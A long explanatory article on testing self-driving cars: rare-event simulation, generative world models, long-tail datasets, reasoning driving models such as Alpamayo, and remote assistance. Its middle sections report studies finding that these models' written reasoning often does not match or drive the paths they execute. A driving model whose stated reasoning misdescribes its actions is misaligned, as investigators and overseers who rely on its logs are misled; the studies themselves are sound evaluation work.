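In a simulated test over 400 metres of two-lane highway, the method raised the frequency of crashes from one in 6.3 million runs to one in about 310. After weighting, the estimated crash rate matched the one from ordinary simulation. The method reached a set level of precision in 91,000 runs, while ordinary simulation needed 190 million, about 2,100 times as many. This reduction was smaller than the 20,000-fold rise in crash frequency because the crashes had different weights. The researchers also drove a real car among virtual traffic on two test tracks. They needed 156 and 117 runs, compared with an estimated 20 million or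 more on each track without the method.

The same group has since built TeraSim, an open-source simulator that adds pedestrians, cyclists and roadworks. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, combined this approach with a driving test of 14 set scenarios. They applied both to Autoware, an open-source driving system. It failed at least six of the scenarios, and in the simulated traffic it crashed about three times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as their figure for human drivers. The simulated traffic also revealed a fault nobody had been looking for, in which Autoware stopped unexpectedly at certain roundabouts. Its developers then corrected it.

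A crash rate from such a simulation still covers only what the simulation contains. Feng and colleagues varied the road layout and the movements of other vehicles, but not the weather or temporary changes to the road. Flood water and an officer's hand signals therefore could not appear, and weighting the results cannot correct for their absence. *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) criticises importance sampling more generally for relying on simplified traffic models. Its method searches directly for dangerous paths and penalises those that stray too far from normal traffic.

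### Scenes that no car has recorded

A simulator can test prediction and planning just by moving vehicles on a map. To test perception too, it has to produce camera images and lidar data that change as the car moves. One method reconstructs a three-dimensional scene from a recording and shows it from a new position. According to Waymo (2026), the images break down if the car strays too far from the original route, because the recording doesn't contain what the car would see there.

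A generative world model creates the images itself. Waymo based its World Model on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that learned to generate interactive scenes by training on a very large and varied collection of videos. Waymo then trained it further to produce lidar data that matches the images. Engineers can specify how the car drives, where other road users are, or the weather, and can describe an entirely new scene in words. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant and a broken-down truck facing the wrong way. The model can also convert ordinary dashcam footage into what a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded.

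Developers can check the ordinary traffic that a world model generates against reality. They can hide the end of a real recording, have the model continue it many times, and compare the speeds, gaps and braking with what happened. They can also run the same detector on real and generated images to see whether it makes the same mistakes. Neither check is possible for an encounter with an elephant if no Waymo car has met one. The model has to extrapolate how the elephant reflects laser pulses, or reacts to a car that stops in front of it, from other things it has learned.

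Sun and colleagues warned in 2025 that generative models of this kind often produced scenes that looked right but had road users who behaved implausibly or broke the laws of physics, and that longer simulations were worse. Waymo also says that quality is harder to maintain over time, and has built a more efficient version of its model for long scenes. If a car fails because a scene is unrealistic, engineers waste time on a problem that doesn't exist. It is worse if the car passes because the scene is too easy, since nobody has a reason to investigate. World models are therefore probably more reliable for testing whether a car notices a strange object than for testing how it responds to strange behaviour.

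The details of a simulated flood can matter a great deal. Waymo's February 2026 announcement included a simulated flooded cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it. That April, one of its cars drove into flood water on a faster road. Waymo hasn't said whether it used simulated floods to train or test the car's software. A useful rehearsal for the April flood would have needed a fast road, traffic behind the car, and a realistic consequence for entering deep water.

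### Public collections of rare scenes

University researchers don't have fleets, so they depend on the clips that companies release. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes Waymo's collection for end-to-end models, which has 4,021 clips of 20 seconds each. That comes to 22 hours, although the paper says about 12. Waymo selected the clips using rules that flag, for example, a construction zone or an animal, together with a language model that can interpret images. In a trial on 6.4 million miles of driving, this method picked out 6,888 miles, and human reviewers kept about 30% of the selection, or roughly 0.03% of the original driving.

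At that rate, a person who drives 900,000 miles in a lifetime would encounter about 270 miles of such driving. Though uncommon, most of these scenes must be far more frequent than the once-in-10-million-miles situations in the earlier example.

Motional's nuReasoning is larger, with 20,000 clips totalling about 105 hours, which Kannan says came from 10,000 hours of driving. Huang, Liu and colleagues (*nuReasoning*, 2026) had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rate the difficulty of each candidate clip from 1 to 10, using the front camera. Human experts reviewed the clips that scored 5 or more and confirmed 82% of them. To be included, a clip had to show something unusual that changed what the car did, for example by making it brake or change lanes. Smaller collections include the 1,000 scenarios of Wagner and colleagues.

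The 82% measures precision, so it doesn't show how many difficult scenes Gemini scored below 5, and those could include the ones that language models understand least. The rule about behaviour has a similar gap: it would probably have caught Koopman slowing down for the dog on the invisible leash, but not a car that carried on at full speed because it had noticed nothing wrong.

Each nuReasoning clip comes with explanations of the scene, the decision and the likely results of other choices. Motional (2026) gives the example of a car that stops in roadworks at night and seems confused, but is waiting for a small animal to cross. Huang and colleagues found that training on these explanations raised a model's planning score from 65 to 73 out of 100, even though the model wrote no explanations while planning. A version that did write them took more than eight times as long and scored no better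 than a comparable version that didn't.

The test is open-loop, however, and half of the non-safety score depends on how closely the planned path matches the recorded one, so a different but equally good response loses points. In Waymo's collection, experts rated three possible paths for each scene in the validation set, so more than one can score well. Neither test shows whether a car could recover from its own mistake, which Waymo's cars failed to do in closed freeway lanes.

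### Hazards that nobody has listed

ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, covers harm that a driving system causes when nothing in it has broken. This subject, called the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), includes the "functional insufficiency" that NHTSA's head described in July 2026. The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them.

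| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Developers check that the car handles it | Developers improve the design or restrict where the car drives, then test again |
| **Unknown** | No direct action | Developers search for it and provide evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable |

Under the standard, developers decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable and how much testing would support a claim that they have met it. They then look for unknown hazards, for instance through long drives on varied roads and randomised simulation, and continue to monitor the cars after release. The standard doesn't require them to eliminate unknown hazards, because that would be impossible to verify.

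A list of scenarios can't provide this evidence by itself, because testing a car on every item doesn't show how it performs in situations the list leaves out. The 14 scenarios used by Liu and colleagues represent 71.5% of the crashes in their chosen driving conditions, but that percentage is based on crashes involving human drivers. An automated car can fail in ways that human drivers don't, such as passing a school bus in order to get out of its way. Liu and colleagues accept that set scenarios aren't enough, so they also estimate an overall crash rate.

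Developers can instead measure how often their cars meet a hazard that isn't on the list. If new hazards arise at *r* per mile, the chance of meeting none in *M* miles is e<sup>−rM</sup>, which falls to 5% when *rM* = 3. After 10 million miles without a new hazard, developers can be 95% confident that new ones arise less than once every 3.3 million miles on average. This estimate applies only to the same software in the same conditions. Waymo's August 2025 release introduced the school bus fault, so no amount of driving with the previous version could have revealed it.

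## Do models that reason in language handle rare situations better?

Searching recordings and generating scenes prepare a car only for hazards somebody thought to look for. Some developers hope that general knowledge will help with the rest. They start from vision-language models (VLMs), which learn from images and text. Some extend these into vision-language-action models (VLAs), which also output a path for the car. Many of these models write out their reasoning before choosing a path.

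### What text and images can add

A fleet can drive millions of miles and encounter only a handful of burning cars. The internet has many pictures of fires, with captions that name them and articles that explain why people should stay away. A vision-language model learns to link flames in a camera image to what it has learned from text about fire. It then only has to learn from driving data how to stop or turn around, and there are plenty of examples of both.

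This knowledge could affect the car's path in two ways. It could shape the model's internal calculations during training, so that flames in the image change the path without the model writing anything. Or the model could write a "chain of thought" while it drives and base the path on that text. Chains of thought often help language models with mathematics, because each written step becomes an input to the next.

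### From camera images to a path

The chip company NVIDIA publishes a family of driving models called Alpamayo. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes one that writes out its reasoning before it acts. In one of the paper's examples, the car approaches an all-way stop while a black SUV and a white pickup truck are in the junction.

1. Two forward-facing cameras, one wide-angle and one telephoto, supply the last two seconds of video.
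2. An encoder divides each image into small squares and turns them into tokens, which here are lists of numbers that a language model can process like words. An image of 448 by 280 pixels becomes 160 tokens.
3. The VLM takes in these tokens, the car's recent motion and any navigation instruction, and writes its reasoning one token at a time. In this case, it wrote that the car was stopping because of the stop sign and traffic, and had to yield to the SUV and the pickup.
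4. A smaller network, the action expert, produces 64 pairs of numbers, one for each tenth of a second. Each pair gives the car's acceleration and how sharply it turns.
5. Equations of motion convert these numbers into positions for the car to follow.

The action expert uses a method called flow matching. During training, it receives a mixture of the recorded control values *a* and random noise ε,

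*a*<sub>t</sub> = *t* *a* + (1 − *t*) ε,

where *t* runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the recorded values). It learns to output the direction from the noise to the recorded values, *a* − ε. On the road, it starts from noise and takes ten steps, each a tenth of the way. If the right acceleration is −2 m/s² and the noise happens to be +1, the direction is −3, and ten steps of −0.3 lead to −2. Different noise can lead to a different path, such as one that passes an obstacle on the other side. This is much faster than writing the path as 128 tokens, one after another.

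The action expert has access to both the written reasoning and the VLM's internal record of the images, and the design doesn't force the path to follow the text.

### Where the explanations come from

Recordings of driving don't include the driver's reasons, so NVIDIA had to add them. The model first learned to predict paths from 80,000 hours of driving in 25 countries. It then trained on 700,000 video clips with written explanations.

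Explanations in older datasets are often vague ("be cautious") or cite irrelevant facts such as sunny weather. Some refer to events that happened after the decision. An annotator who has watched the whole clip may write that the car braked for a cyclist who only came into view a second later. A model that trains on many such explanations could learn to cite objects that it hasn't seen.

NVIDIA's annotators list possible causes using only the two seconds before the decision. They then watch the next six seconds and pick the car's action from a fixed list that includes yielding and changing lanes. OpenAI's GPT-5 labels most of the clips by a similar procedure, and people label or check roughly a tenth. The explanations are still guesses, because nobody asked the drivers why they acted as they did.

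After this training, the model could still cite things that were not in the scene, or write one plan and follow another. NVIDIA addressed both faults with reinforcement learning. Another AI model scored each explanation from 0 to 5 against the reference. NVIDIA also rewarded the driving model when its text matched its path in both speed and steering, and when the path was smooth, free of collisions and close to the human driver's. *Alpamayo-R1* reports that reinforcement learning raised the reasoning score by 45% and the agreement between text and path by 37%.

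### Alpamayo's results

In the main accuracy test, the model proposes six paths, and its error is the average distance between the recorded path and the closest of the six. NVIDIA compared two versions of a small model, one trained further on explanations and paths and the other on paths alone. The explanations reduced the error over about six seconds from 0.83 to 0.79 metres on a broad set of scenes, and from 0.99 to 0.87 metres, or 13%, on difficult ones. The larger gain on difficult scenes fits the idea that general knowledge helps most where driving data is scarce. However, the test counts only the closest path, which may not be the one the car would drive.

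In simulation, the model left the road 35% less often than a version that produced only paths, and it had 25% fewer close encounters with other road users. The test had 75 scenes of 20 seconds each, so a 25% reduction could mean nine close encounters instead of twelve. The other road users repeated their recorded movements and did not react to the car.

In road tests, NVIDIA measured a delay of 99 milliseconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres. This is short enough for ordinary driving, and it shows that a car's software can generate a brief explanation in real time.

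The latest version is much larger. According to NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026), it has 34 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and was trained on about 115,000 hours of video and 3.7 million explanations. It needs about 70 gigabytes of memory on a data-centre chip. NVIDIA mainly intends it as a "teacher" that labels data and trains smaller models for use in cars, according to the company's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training*.

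The extra size has brought little measurable improvement in driving. NVIDIA reports a path error of 0.911 metres for the new model and 0.916 metres for the smaller Alpamayo 1.5 Nano. In simulations of 913 difficult scenes, the new model scored 1.50 ± 0.13 and the smaller one 1.37 ± 0.10, so the difference could be due to chance. *Alpamayo-R1* defines this score as the average number of kilometres between incidents in which the car leaves the road or comes too close to someone. An incident every 1.5 kilometres is far too frequent for a driverless car, even in difficult scenes.

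NVIDIA's figures also suggest that general models are better at reasoning about a scene than at locating the objects in it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.502 on NVIDIA's test of driving reasoning, ahead of Alpamayo 2 Super at 0.433. But when NVIDIA had models draw boxes around the objects they mentioned, the general model Qwen3-VL scored only 0.17 for overlap with the correct boxes, where 1 is a perfect match, while Alpamayo 2 Super scored 0.71.

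### Waymo's fast and slow parts

Waymo divides the work between two networks. The sensor fusion encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data over time and quickly produces a list of objects, along with learned descriptions that carry more detail than the list. The driving VLM, which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini, works more slowly and uses only camera images. Both feed a third network, the world decoder, which predicts what other road users will do and generates a path.

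Waymo's example is a vehicle on fire. The encoder detects a stationary vehicle with a clear lane beside it, so based on geometry alone, the car could drive past. The VLM identifies the fire and sends a hint that the car should take another route or turn around.

The VLM's hint can safely arrive late if the problem is visible from far away. A car at 50 km/h covers 28 metres in two seconds, which is acceptable when a fire is 200 metres ahead. That delay is far too long when a child runs out from behind an SUV, so the encoder has to handle that case without the VLM. "Milliseconds really matter," Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov said of such cases in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Alpamayo doesn't divide the work this way, because it produces its path after the text.

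The full-size networks are too big to run in a car. Waymo uses them to train smaller "student" models with the same structure, a process called distillation.

A separate layer of software checks every path before the car follows it. According to Waymo, this layer also uses AI and is a hard backstop against paths that would break a physical limit or a traffic law, or risk a collision. The check is possible partly because the networks produce an explicit list of objects and road features. This is probably also a weakness, because if the networks haven't recognised that a row of cones closes a lane, a check that relies on their output has no basis for rejecting a path into it.

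Waymo described this design in late 2025, and the following year its cars drove into flood water and into closed lanes. The public accounts don't show what signals the VLM produced in those cases. In the flood, the car detected the water and slowed down but didn't decide to stop, which is the kind of judgement a VLM should supply.

### A thousand scenes from Germany

Waymo and NVIDIA both have an interest in their own results, but Wagner and colleagues tested models that other groups had built. They used their own dataset, KITScenes LongTail, which has 1,000 nine-second scenes they recorded over two years around Karlsruhe, Heidelberg, Mannheim and the Black Forest. The scenes include accidents, road closures, roadworks, snow and overtaking at more than 100 km/h. Each comes with an instruction, such as "overtake truck driving on the right". The models received the first four seconds of each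 scene and had to plan the next five. The main test used 400 of the scenes.

Some of the scenes are not very rare. Night driving counts as long-tail because only about 12% of the scenes in nuScenes, an older public dataset, take place at night, but a robotaxi company has plenty of night driving in its data.

The researchers scored each planned path from 0 to 10 with a multi-maneuver score. Every scene has three reference paths. A reference is worth 10 if it is the human expert's path, 7 if it shows the right maneuver at the wrong speed, 4 if it shows a reasonable maneuver that ignores the instruction, 1 if it goes off the road, and 0 if it ends in a crash. The program finds the reference closest to the planned path and multiplies its score by how similar the two are. For example, a path that is 75% similar to the wrong-speed reference scores 0.75 × 7 = 5.25. Jerky or winding paths lose up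 to two points. A path that resembles none of the references normally scores 3.5.

The last three columns of the table compare what the models wrote with what they did.

| Model | Score | Scenes with all stated actions executed | How often the stated plan scored better | Score when executing the stated plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Driving models without written reasoning** | | | | |
| UniAD | 3.29 | – | – | – |
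| DMAD | 3.52 | – | – | – |
| Epona | 2.74 | – | – | – |
| **Driving models that reason** | | | | |
| AutoVLA | 3.13 | 29% | 86% | 3.90 |
| OneVL | 3.91 | 39% | 80% | 4.42 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 4.69 | 16% | 46% | 4.30 |
| Alpamayo 2 | 5.06 | 14% | 38% | 4.69 |
| **Robotics models that reason** | | | | |
| Cosmos-Reason2 | 3.65 | 50% | 76% | 4.01 |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 4.40 | 44% | 68% | 4.55 |
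| Molmo2-ER | 2.15 | 3% | 80% | 3.49 |
| **General models** | | | | |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.05 | 39% | 61% | 4.10 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 4.18 | 33% | 68% | 4.31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.57 | 30% | 85% | 3.89 |

Most of the models that reason scored higher than the three that don't, but AutoVLA scored lower than UniAD and DMAD, and Molmo2-ER scored lowest of all. The general models did well for models with no driving-specific training that received only one camera image and the car's past path.

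No model did well in absolute terms. Wagner and colleagues interpret average scores around 4 to mean that the typical path was safe but ignored the instruction, which seems too generous. Alpamayo 2's median score was 3.5, the score given to a path that matches none of the references, and such a path could break traffic rules.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. Alpamayo 2's training data covers about 115,000 hours of driving, while UniAD was trained on nuScenes, which has less than six hours. The better scores could come from more data and a larger model.

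### Stated and executed actions

To compare each model's reasoning with its planned path, the researchers extracted a speed command and a steering command from the reasoning for the first three seconds, and another of each for the last two. A small language model matched the text to the closest of five speed commands and five steering commands, and rules classified the planned path in the same way. In 50% to 97% of scenes, depending on the model, at least one of the four stated actions did not match the path. When the general models reasoned in Spanish or Chinese, this happened in 58% to 79% of scenes.

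These figures make the disagreement look worse than it is, because a scene counts as a match only if all four actions match. On average, 56% of Alpamayo 2's stated actions matched its path. If the matches were independent, all four would match in only 0.56<sup>4</sup> ≈ 10% of scenes, and the actual figure was 14%. The categories also have sharp cutoffs, so at city speeds a path that ends 1.4 metres to the left counts as steering "slightly" left, but one that ends 1.6 metres to the left does not. Alpamayo's result may also be lower because NVIDIA trains it to explain its next decision, not to give commands for two separate periods. But even 56% is poor agreement for an explanation that should describe what the car is about to do.

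Wagner and colleagues then tested whether the models' stated commands were better than their paths. They used a simple model of how a car moves to convert the commands into new paths. For example, "decelerate slightly" became braking at about 1.3 m/s² at city speeds. The new paths improved the average score of eight of the ten models. Excluding ties, AutoVLA's new path beat its original path 86% of the time.

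One reason may be that general models are bad at writing coordinates. They had to write each path as a list of 25 points, which requires much more spatial precision than "slow down and steer slightly left". The researchers had also tuned the converter on 500 scenes from the same dataset, whereas the models had never trained on any of them, so some of the improvement probably comes from this tuning and not from better judgement in the text.

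The two Alpamayo models were the exceptions. They planned the best paths of all, and following their stated commands made the results worse.

### Driving without the explanation

Removing the models' reasoning made little difference to their paths in the Karlsruhe tests, though it should make a path worse if the path depends on the reasoning. Alpamayo 2's score rose from 5.06 to 5.10 when the researchers hid the written reasoning from the part that produces the path, and Alpamayo 1.5's rose from 4.69 to 4.81. AutoVLA's score rose from 3.13 to 3.30 when it wrote no reasoning. OneVL's score fell from 3.91 to 3.85 without the internal tokens it uses to reason before it produces any text.

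The researchers also raised the "temperature" of both Alpamayo models, a setting that makes their word choices more random, until the reasoning became nonsense. One explanation began "Slow for the" and then broke down into fragments of code and several languages. The paths got only moderately worse, so the action expert was probably relying mainly on the images, which it can access directly.

NVIDIA's own results can be reconciled with this, because *Alpamayo-R1* compares a model trained on explanations with one that was not, and the benefit may have come from the training. That would also fit the nuReasoning results, where training on explanations helped planning but writing them did not. If this holds generally, developers can train a model on explanations and then let it drive without writing any, which would also reduce the delay.

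The evidence has two gaps. The Karlsruhe test was open-loop, so no car drove the planned paths. An average over 400 scenes could also hide a few in which the reasoning was decisive, and those would be the most important ones for safety.

### Can investigators trust the text?

NVIDIA suggests using Alpamayo's reasoning to help developers find out whether a failure began in perception, reasoning or action. But a car's logged reasoning is weak evidence of why it did anything if it would have taken nearly the same path with nonsense in the log. Suppose a car drives into a closed lane and its log reads "slowing for the cones ahead". An investigator might conclude that the car recognised the closure and then failed to steer around it, even if the logged sentence had little effect on the car's path.

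Agreement between the text and the path wouldn't show that the text influenced the path either. OneVL's text and path agreed fully in 39% of scenes, more than for any other driving model in the test, but its text has no influence on its path because both come from the same internal tokens.

Wagner and colleagues argue that the text is a more trustworthy basis for an audit than people assume, because it usually describes a better action than the car's own. That makes the text useful as a source of better plans, but it doesn't explain why the car did what it did, which is what an investigator needs to know. A company could still treat disagreement between text and path as a warning sign, but with Alpamayo 2 that warning would appear in 86% of these scenes.

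A more direct test would be to edit the text. If researchers replaced "stop for the road worker" with "continue past the road worker" and the path stayed the same, the text would not be determining the path. Replacing the text with nonsense is a weaker test, because a model might ignore nonsense but follow a sensible sentence.

### Making the path follow the words

In *SteerVLA*, Gao, Tan and colleagues (2026) tried to strengthen the link with a system of two models. The first reasons about the other road users in the camera image and writes a detailed instruction, such as to accelerate cautiously and steer slightly left to avoid roadworks. The second uses the image and the instruction, but not the reasoning, to produce the path. To train the models, the researchers used Gemini to rewrite simple labels such as "turn left" to include how sharply and how cautiously the car had turned.

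On Bench2Drive's simulated routes, SteerVLA scored 90.7 out of 100. SimLingo, an earlier model that also writes its intention before it drives, scored 85.9. Splitting the work between two models but keeping SimLingo's original labels gave 88.8, so the split accounts for more of the gain than the detailed labels and the reasoning do.

The gap was wider on 80 routes with accidents, roadworks and other less common situations, where SteerVLA scored 91.9 and SimLingo 83.9. Almost all of this gain came from 25 of the routes.

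| Situation | Routes | SimLingo | SteerVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roadworks | 10 | 62.7 | 96.5 |
| Traffic accident | 10 | 68.9 | 86.3 |
| Blocked junction | 5 | 76.9 | 100 |
| The other eight situations, on average | 55 | 91.1 | 91.4 |

In most of these cases, the car has to work out that a lane is unusable and find a way around, so the result fits the idea that reasoning helps. But a model can get a high score without written reasoning. The sensor-based model that Nguyen and colleagues tested had already scored 95 on Bench2Drive, although it had more sensors than SteerVLA, which uses a single camera.

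Gao and colleagues did not help build SimLingo, so their results are also an outside closed-loop test of it, although they had an interest in beating it. In one case, both systems wrote that the car should slow down behind a blue vehicle. SteerVLA's car slowed at once. SimLingo's slowed too late and hit the vehicle, which shows that a gap between the stated and executed action can lead to a collision.

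SteerVLA took 2.51 seconds to produce each path, and the simulator paused each time until it finished. A real car at 50 km/h would travel 35 metres in that time. The researchers had not tried to make it faster. It also had trouble recovering after a mistake, such as changing lanes too early, probably because its training data consisted mostly of good driving. The Waymo cars that entered closed freeway lanes and kept going also had trouble recovering.

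### One network or several?

In August 2026, Waymo's head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, told Axios that better AI alone is not a shortcut to safe self-driving. Waymo had tried pure end-to-end systems, which use a single network, and found that they did not meet its safety standard at the scale it operates. "Even the best AI models with trillions of parameters still hallucinate," Thirumalai said, and a car can't retry after an error.

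Small error rates add up quickly. If a model analyses the road ten times a second and invents an obstacle once in every 100,000 analyses, it will do so about every 2.8 hours. A fleet of 4,000 cars would have about 1,400 such errors an hour. Software can remove most random errors by waiting for an object to appear several times in a row, though this adds some delay. Waiting doesn't remove errors caused by the scene itself, such as mistaking a picture on the back of a bus for a person, because they repeat. Lidar can show that the picture is flat, which is one argument for Waymo's combination of sensors.

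Wayve and Tesla had already argued for a single network. Wayve, a British self-driving company, argues that a single network can adapt more easily to new cities and conditions, according to Understanding AI. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said in 2025 that the company's older modular software was easier to debug, but that "codifying human values was really difficult". For example, a programmer would struggle to write down how long a car should wait behind a delivery van before it crosses the centre line. Both companies also appeal to the "bitter lesson" of AI research, that simple designs which can use more data and computing power tend to beat those with more human knowledge built in.

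NVIDIA agrees that reasoning models will make cars safer, but it is less committed to a single network. Alpamayo 2 Super can output high-level decisions such as "yield" or "change lanes" for a conventional planner to carry out. This flexibility suits a company that sells computers to carmakers with different designs.

Waymo's and Wayve's designs are more alike than the companies' arguments suggest. Waymo also trains its networks together, using errors in the final path to correct the encoder and the VLM. Wayve's diagram of its single network includes a "safety expert sub-system". Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo said in 2025 that there was "no consensus yet if it should be one component".

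Waymo's long record of operating without human drivers is strong evidence that its design can work. It doesn't show that a single network can't work, though neither Wayve nor Tesla has published evidence from driverless operation on a comparable scale.

Waymo's best argument is that its design makes a planned path easier to check independently. Software can reject a path that would hit a pedestrian only if it has the pedestrian's location. A single network that goes straight from images to a path doesn't provide that information, so a company that wants an independent check needs a second system to detect objects, which repeats much of what Waymo's encoder already does.

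## What happens when the car cannot decide for itself?

Sometimes a car's software can't choose a path, or the independent check rejects every path it proposes. The car can ask a remote worker for help or stop somewhere safe. Its operator can also keep it out of such situations by limiting where and when it drives. Robotaxi companies use all three methods. They work best when one car has an isolated problem, but a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 caused the same problem for hundreds of cars at once.

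### From a doubt to an answer

Much of what the public knows about remote assistance comes from an inquiry by Edward Markey, a US senator. In February 2026 he wrote to Aurora, which makes driverless lorries, and to six other companies: May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, compares Aurora's helpers to the dispatchers who advise human lorry drivers. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) rejects a similar comparison with aircraft dispatchers, because those dispatchers follow a flight throughout, whereas Waymo's helpers respond only when a car requests help.

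Suppose a Waymo car reaches a street where cones and a parked lorry leave a gap only on the wrong side of the centre line. Going by Waymo's reply to Markey, the request would proceed roughly like this:

1. The software judges the scene ambiguous and sends a question. It may do this even when it could confidently proceed.
2. The question goes to a free helper with a certificate for that type of request. Simple types include checking whether the cabin is clean, and harder ones include suggesting a path around an obstacle.
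3. The car remains in control and keeps working on the problem. Waymo says that in the vast majority of cases it finds the answer before the helper replies.
4. Otherwise, the helper reviews the scene and answers the question or suggests a path. On average, this takes "a matter of seconds" from the request.
5. The car compares the suggestion with what its sensors now detect, and follows, delays or rejects it. In one of Waymo's videos, a car delays taking a suggested route because a cyclist is about to ride into it.
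6. The helper returns to the pool, and Waymo logs the exchange.

In remote driving, by contrast, a person steers, accelerates and brakes from a distance. As a last resort, Tesla's helpers can take over a car moving at 2 mph or less and drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that lets a specialist prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph, but says nobody has used it outside training. The other five companies say their helpers don't drive the vehicles. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, reports that Tesla has filed a crash report with NHTSA that is classed as a remote operator collision.

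### What the companies told Markey

The table combines the companies' letters with later answers in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. The delay is the time a signal takes to travel one way between the car and the helper.

| Company | Where the helpers work | One-way delay (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140, at worst 500 |
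| Motional | Nevada | 300 from the car, 80 to it |
| Nuro | United States | 200 |
| Tesla | Texas and California | Not disclosed |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | 150 in the US, 250 abroad |
| Zoox | United States | At worst 333 |

All seven companies refused to disclose how often their helpers intervene, but Waymo's staffing sets an upper limit on its rate. In February 2026, it had about 70 helpers on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, and the fleet drove about 24,000 miles an hour on average. If a request takes 30 seconds, 70 helpers can handle at most 8,400 an hour, or one for about every 2.8 miles of driving. The real rate must be lower because helpers are not always busy, but these figures don't show whether a car needs help every 5 miles or every 500.

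Motional reports that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%, because its cars have become better at changing lanes and avoiding objects. If other requests stayed equally common, obstacle requests fell by more than 99%. But the share would also fall if other requests became more common, so it doesn't show how much less help the cars need overall.

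Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Delay matters much less for remote assistance, because a person needs several seconds to look at the scene and answer. Using helpers abroad adds only 0.2 seconds to the signal's round trip at Waymo. The delay figure would be most useful for Tesla, the only company whose helpers sometimes drive the cars, but Tesla didn't provide it.

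The inquiry also asked about qualifications. About half of Waymo's helpers work in the Philippines and need a Philippine driving licence, not a US one. They learn local US road rules, and Waymo reserves collisions and other complex events for a team based in the US. The other companies require US licences, except for a few Motional helpers who cannot get one because of a physical disability. Aurora's helpers work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's do just under seven hours of active work, with a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes.

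### Koopman's four conditions

Koopman argues that remote assistance makes a car safe only if four things go right:

- The car has to know when to ask.
- The helper has to understand the situation, which may mean reviewing what happened before the request. A live picture might not show that the car passed a "road closed" sign a quarter of a mile back, or that someone is under its wheels.
- The helper needs enough time and authority to solve the problem. Understanding a complex scene can take tens of seconds or longer, while the traffic keeps moving.
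- The company has to keep dangerous mistakes by helpers rare, because the car often can't correct them.

The fourth condition failed in Austin in January 2026, when a Waymo car asked whether a school bus had active signals and a helper wrongly answered "No". All seven companies had assured Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. A car can reject a path that leads into a cyclist because it can detect the cyclist, but the car in Austin asked because it was unsure about the signals, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer. Markey's office suggests that the helper may have lacked a US licence or received outdated images. But the helper was in Michigan, so an overseas workforce can't explain this mistake.

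Making cars more likely to reject advice creates the opposite problem. Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* raises the possibility that a stranded car would reject every suggestion from its helpers.

Remote assistance can help only with problems that leave time for a reply. When a child ran out from behind an SUV in Santa Monica, no car could have sent a person a request and received an answer in time. Waymo says it doesn't design these requests for avoiding collisions. Koopman's claim that every incident in the news is a failure of one of the four conditions therefore seems too broad.

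### Why is it hard to know when to ask?

According to Koopman, machine learning tends to be overconfident in edge cases, and the way neural networks calculate confidence helps explain why. A network that chooses between two labels gives each a score, *z*<sub>1</sub> and *z*<sub>2</sub>, and converts the scores into probabilities:

*P*(label 1) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(z<sub>1</sub> − z<sub>2</sub>)</sup>).

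Only the gap between the scores matters. The two probabilities always add up to 1, which leaves nothing for "neither".

In Koopman's picture of training data from dry and wet roads, suppose the gap between the network's scores for "wet" and "dry" grows as the road looks wetter. A damp road, his point A, might have a gap of 0 and a 50% probability of being wet. That low confidence gives the car a reason to slow down or ask for help. An ordinary wet road with a gap of 2 gets 88%. A flooded road, his point B, lies much further in the same direction. With a gap of 6, the network classifies it as an ordinary wet road with 99.75% confidence, so a check for low confidence would not alert the car.

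Hein and colleagues proved in 2019 that a common type of neural network becomes more confident, approaching 100%, as an input moves away from the training data in almost any direction.

Researchers have several ways to get better estimates. Guo and colleagues showed in 2017 that image classifiers were right less often than their confidence implied, and that dividing all the raw scores by one well-chosen number largely corrected this on familiar data. In the example, dividing by 2 lowers the network's confidence from 99.75% to 95% on the flooded road and from 88% to 73% on the ordinary wet road, so it is still more confident about the flood.

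Another method is to train several networks from different random starting points and compare their answers. They usually agree on familiar scenes but may disagree on unfamiliar ones. If five networks put the probability that a bus's signals are active at 99%, 95%, 80%, 40% and 10%, the disagreement is a reason for the car to ask for help. In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues at Google tested several methods of estimating uncertainty on data that increasingly differed from the training data. All the estimates got worse, but those from groups of networks generally remained the most reliable. However, using several networks takes several times as much computation, and networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake.

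A third method measures how much the scene differs from the training examples, without using the network's answer. This could catch the flood but might miss the dog on an invisible leash, because everything visible in that scene is familiar.

Developers also have to decide how much doubt should trigger a request for help. Suppose a car meets an unfamiliar situation once every 540 miles, as in the earlier example, and judges one scene per mile. If it recognises 95% of unfamiliar scenes but also flags 1% of familiar ones, it makes more than five needless requests for each useful one. More caution means more needless requests, as with alarms about pedestrians. Waymo chose caution for traffic lights that had lost power, and in San Francisco the resulting requests overwhelmed its helpers.

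### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

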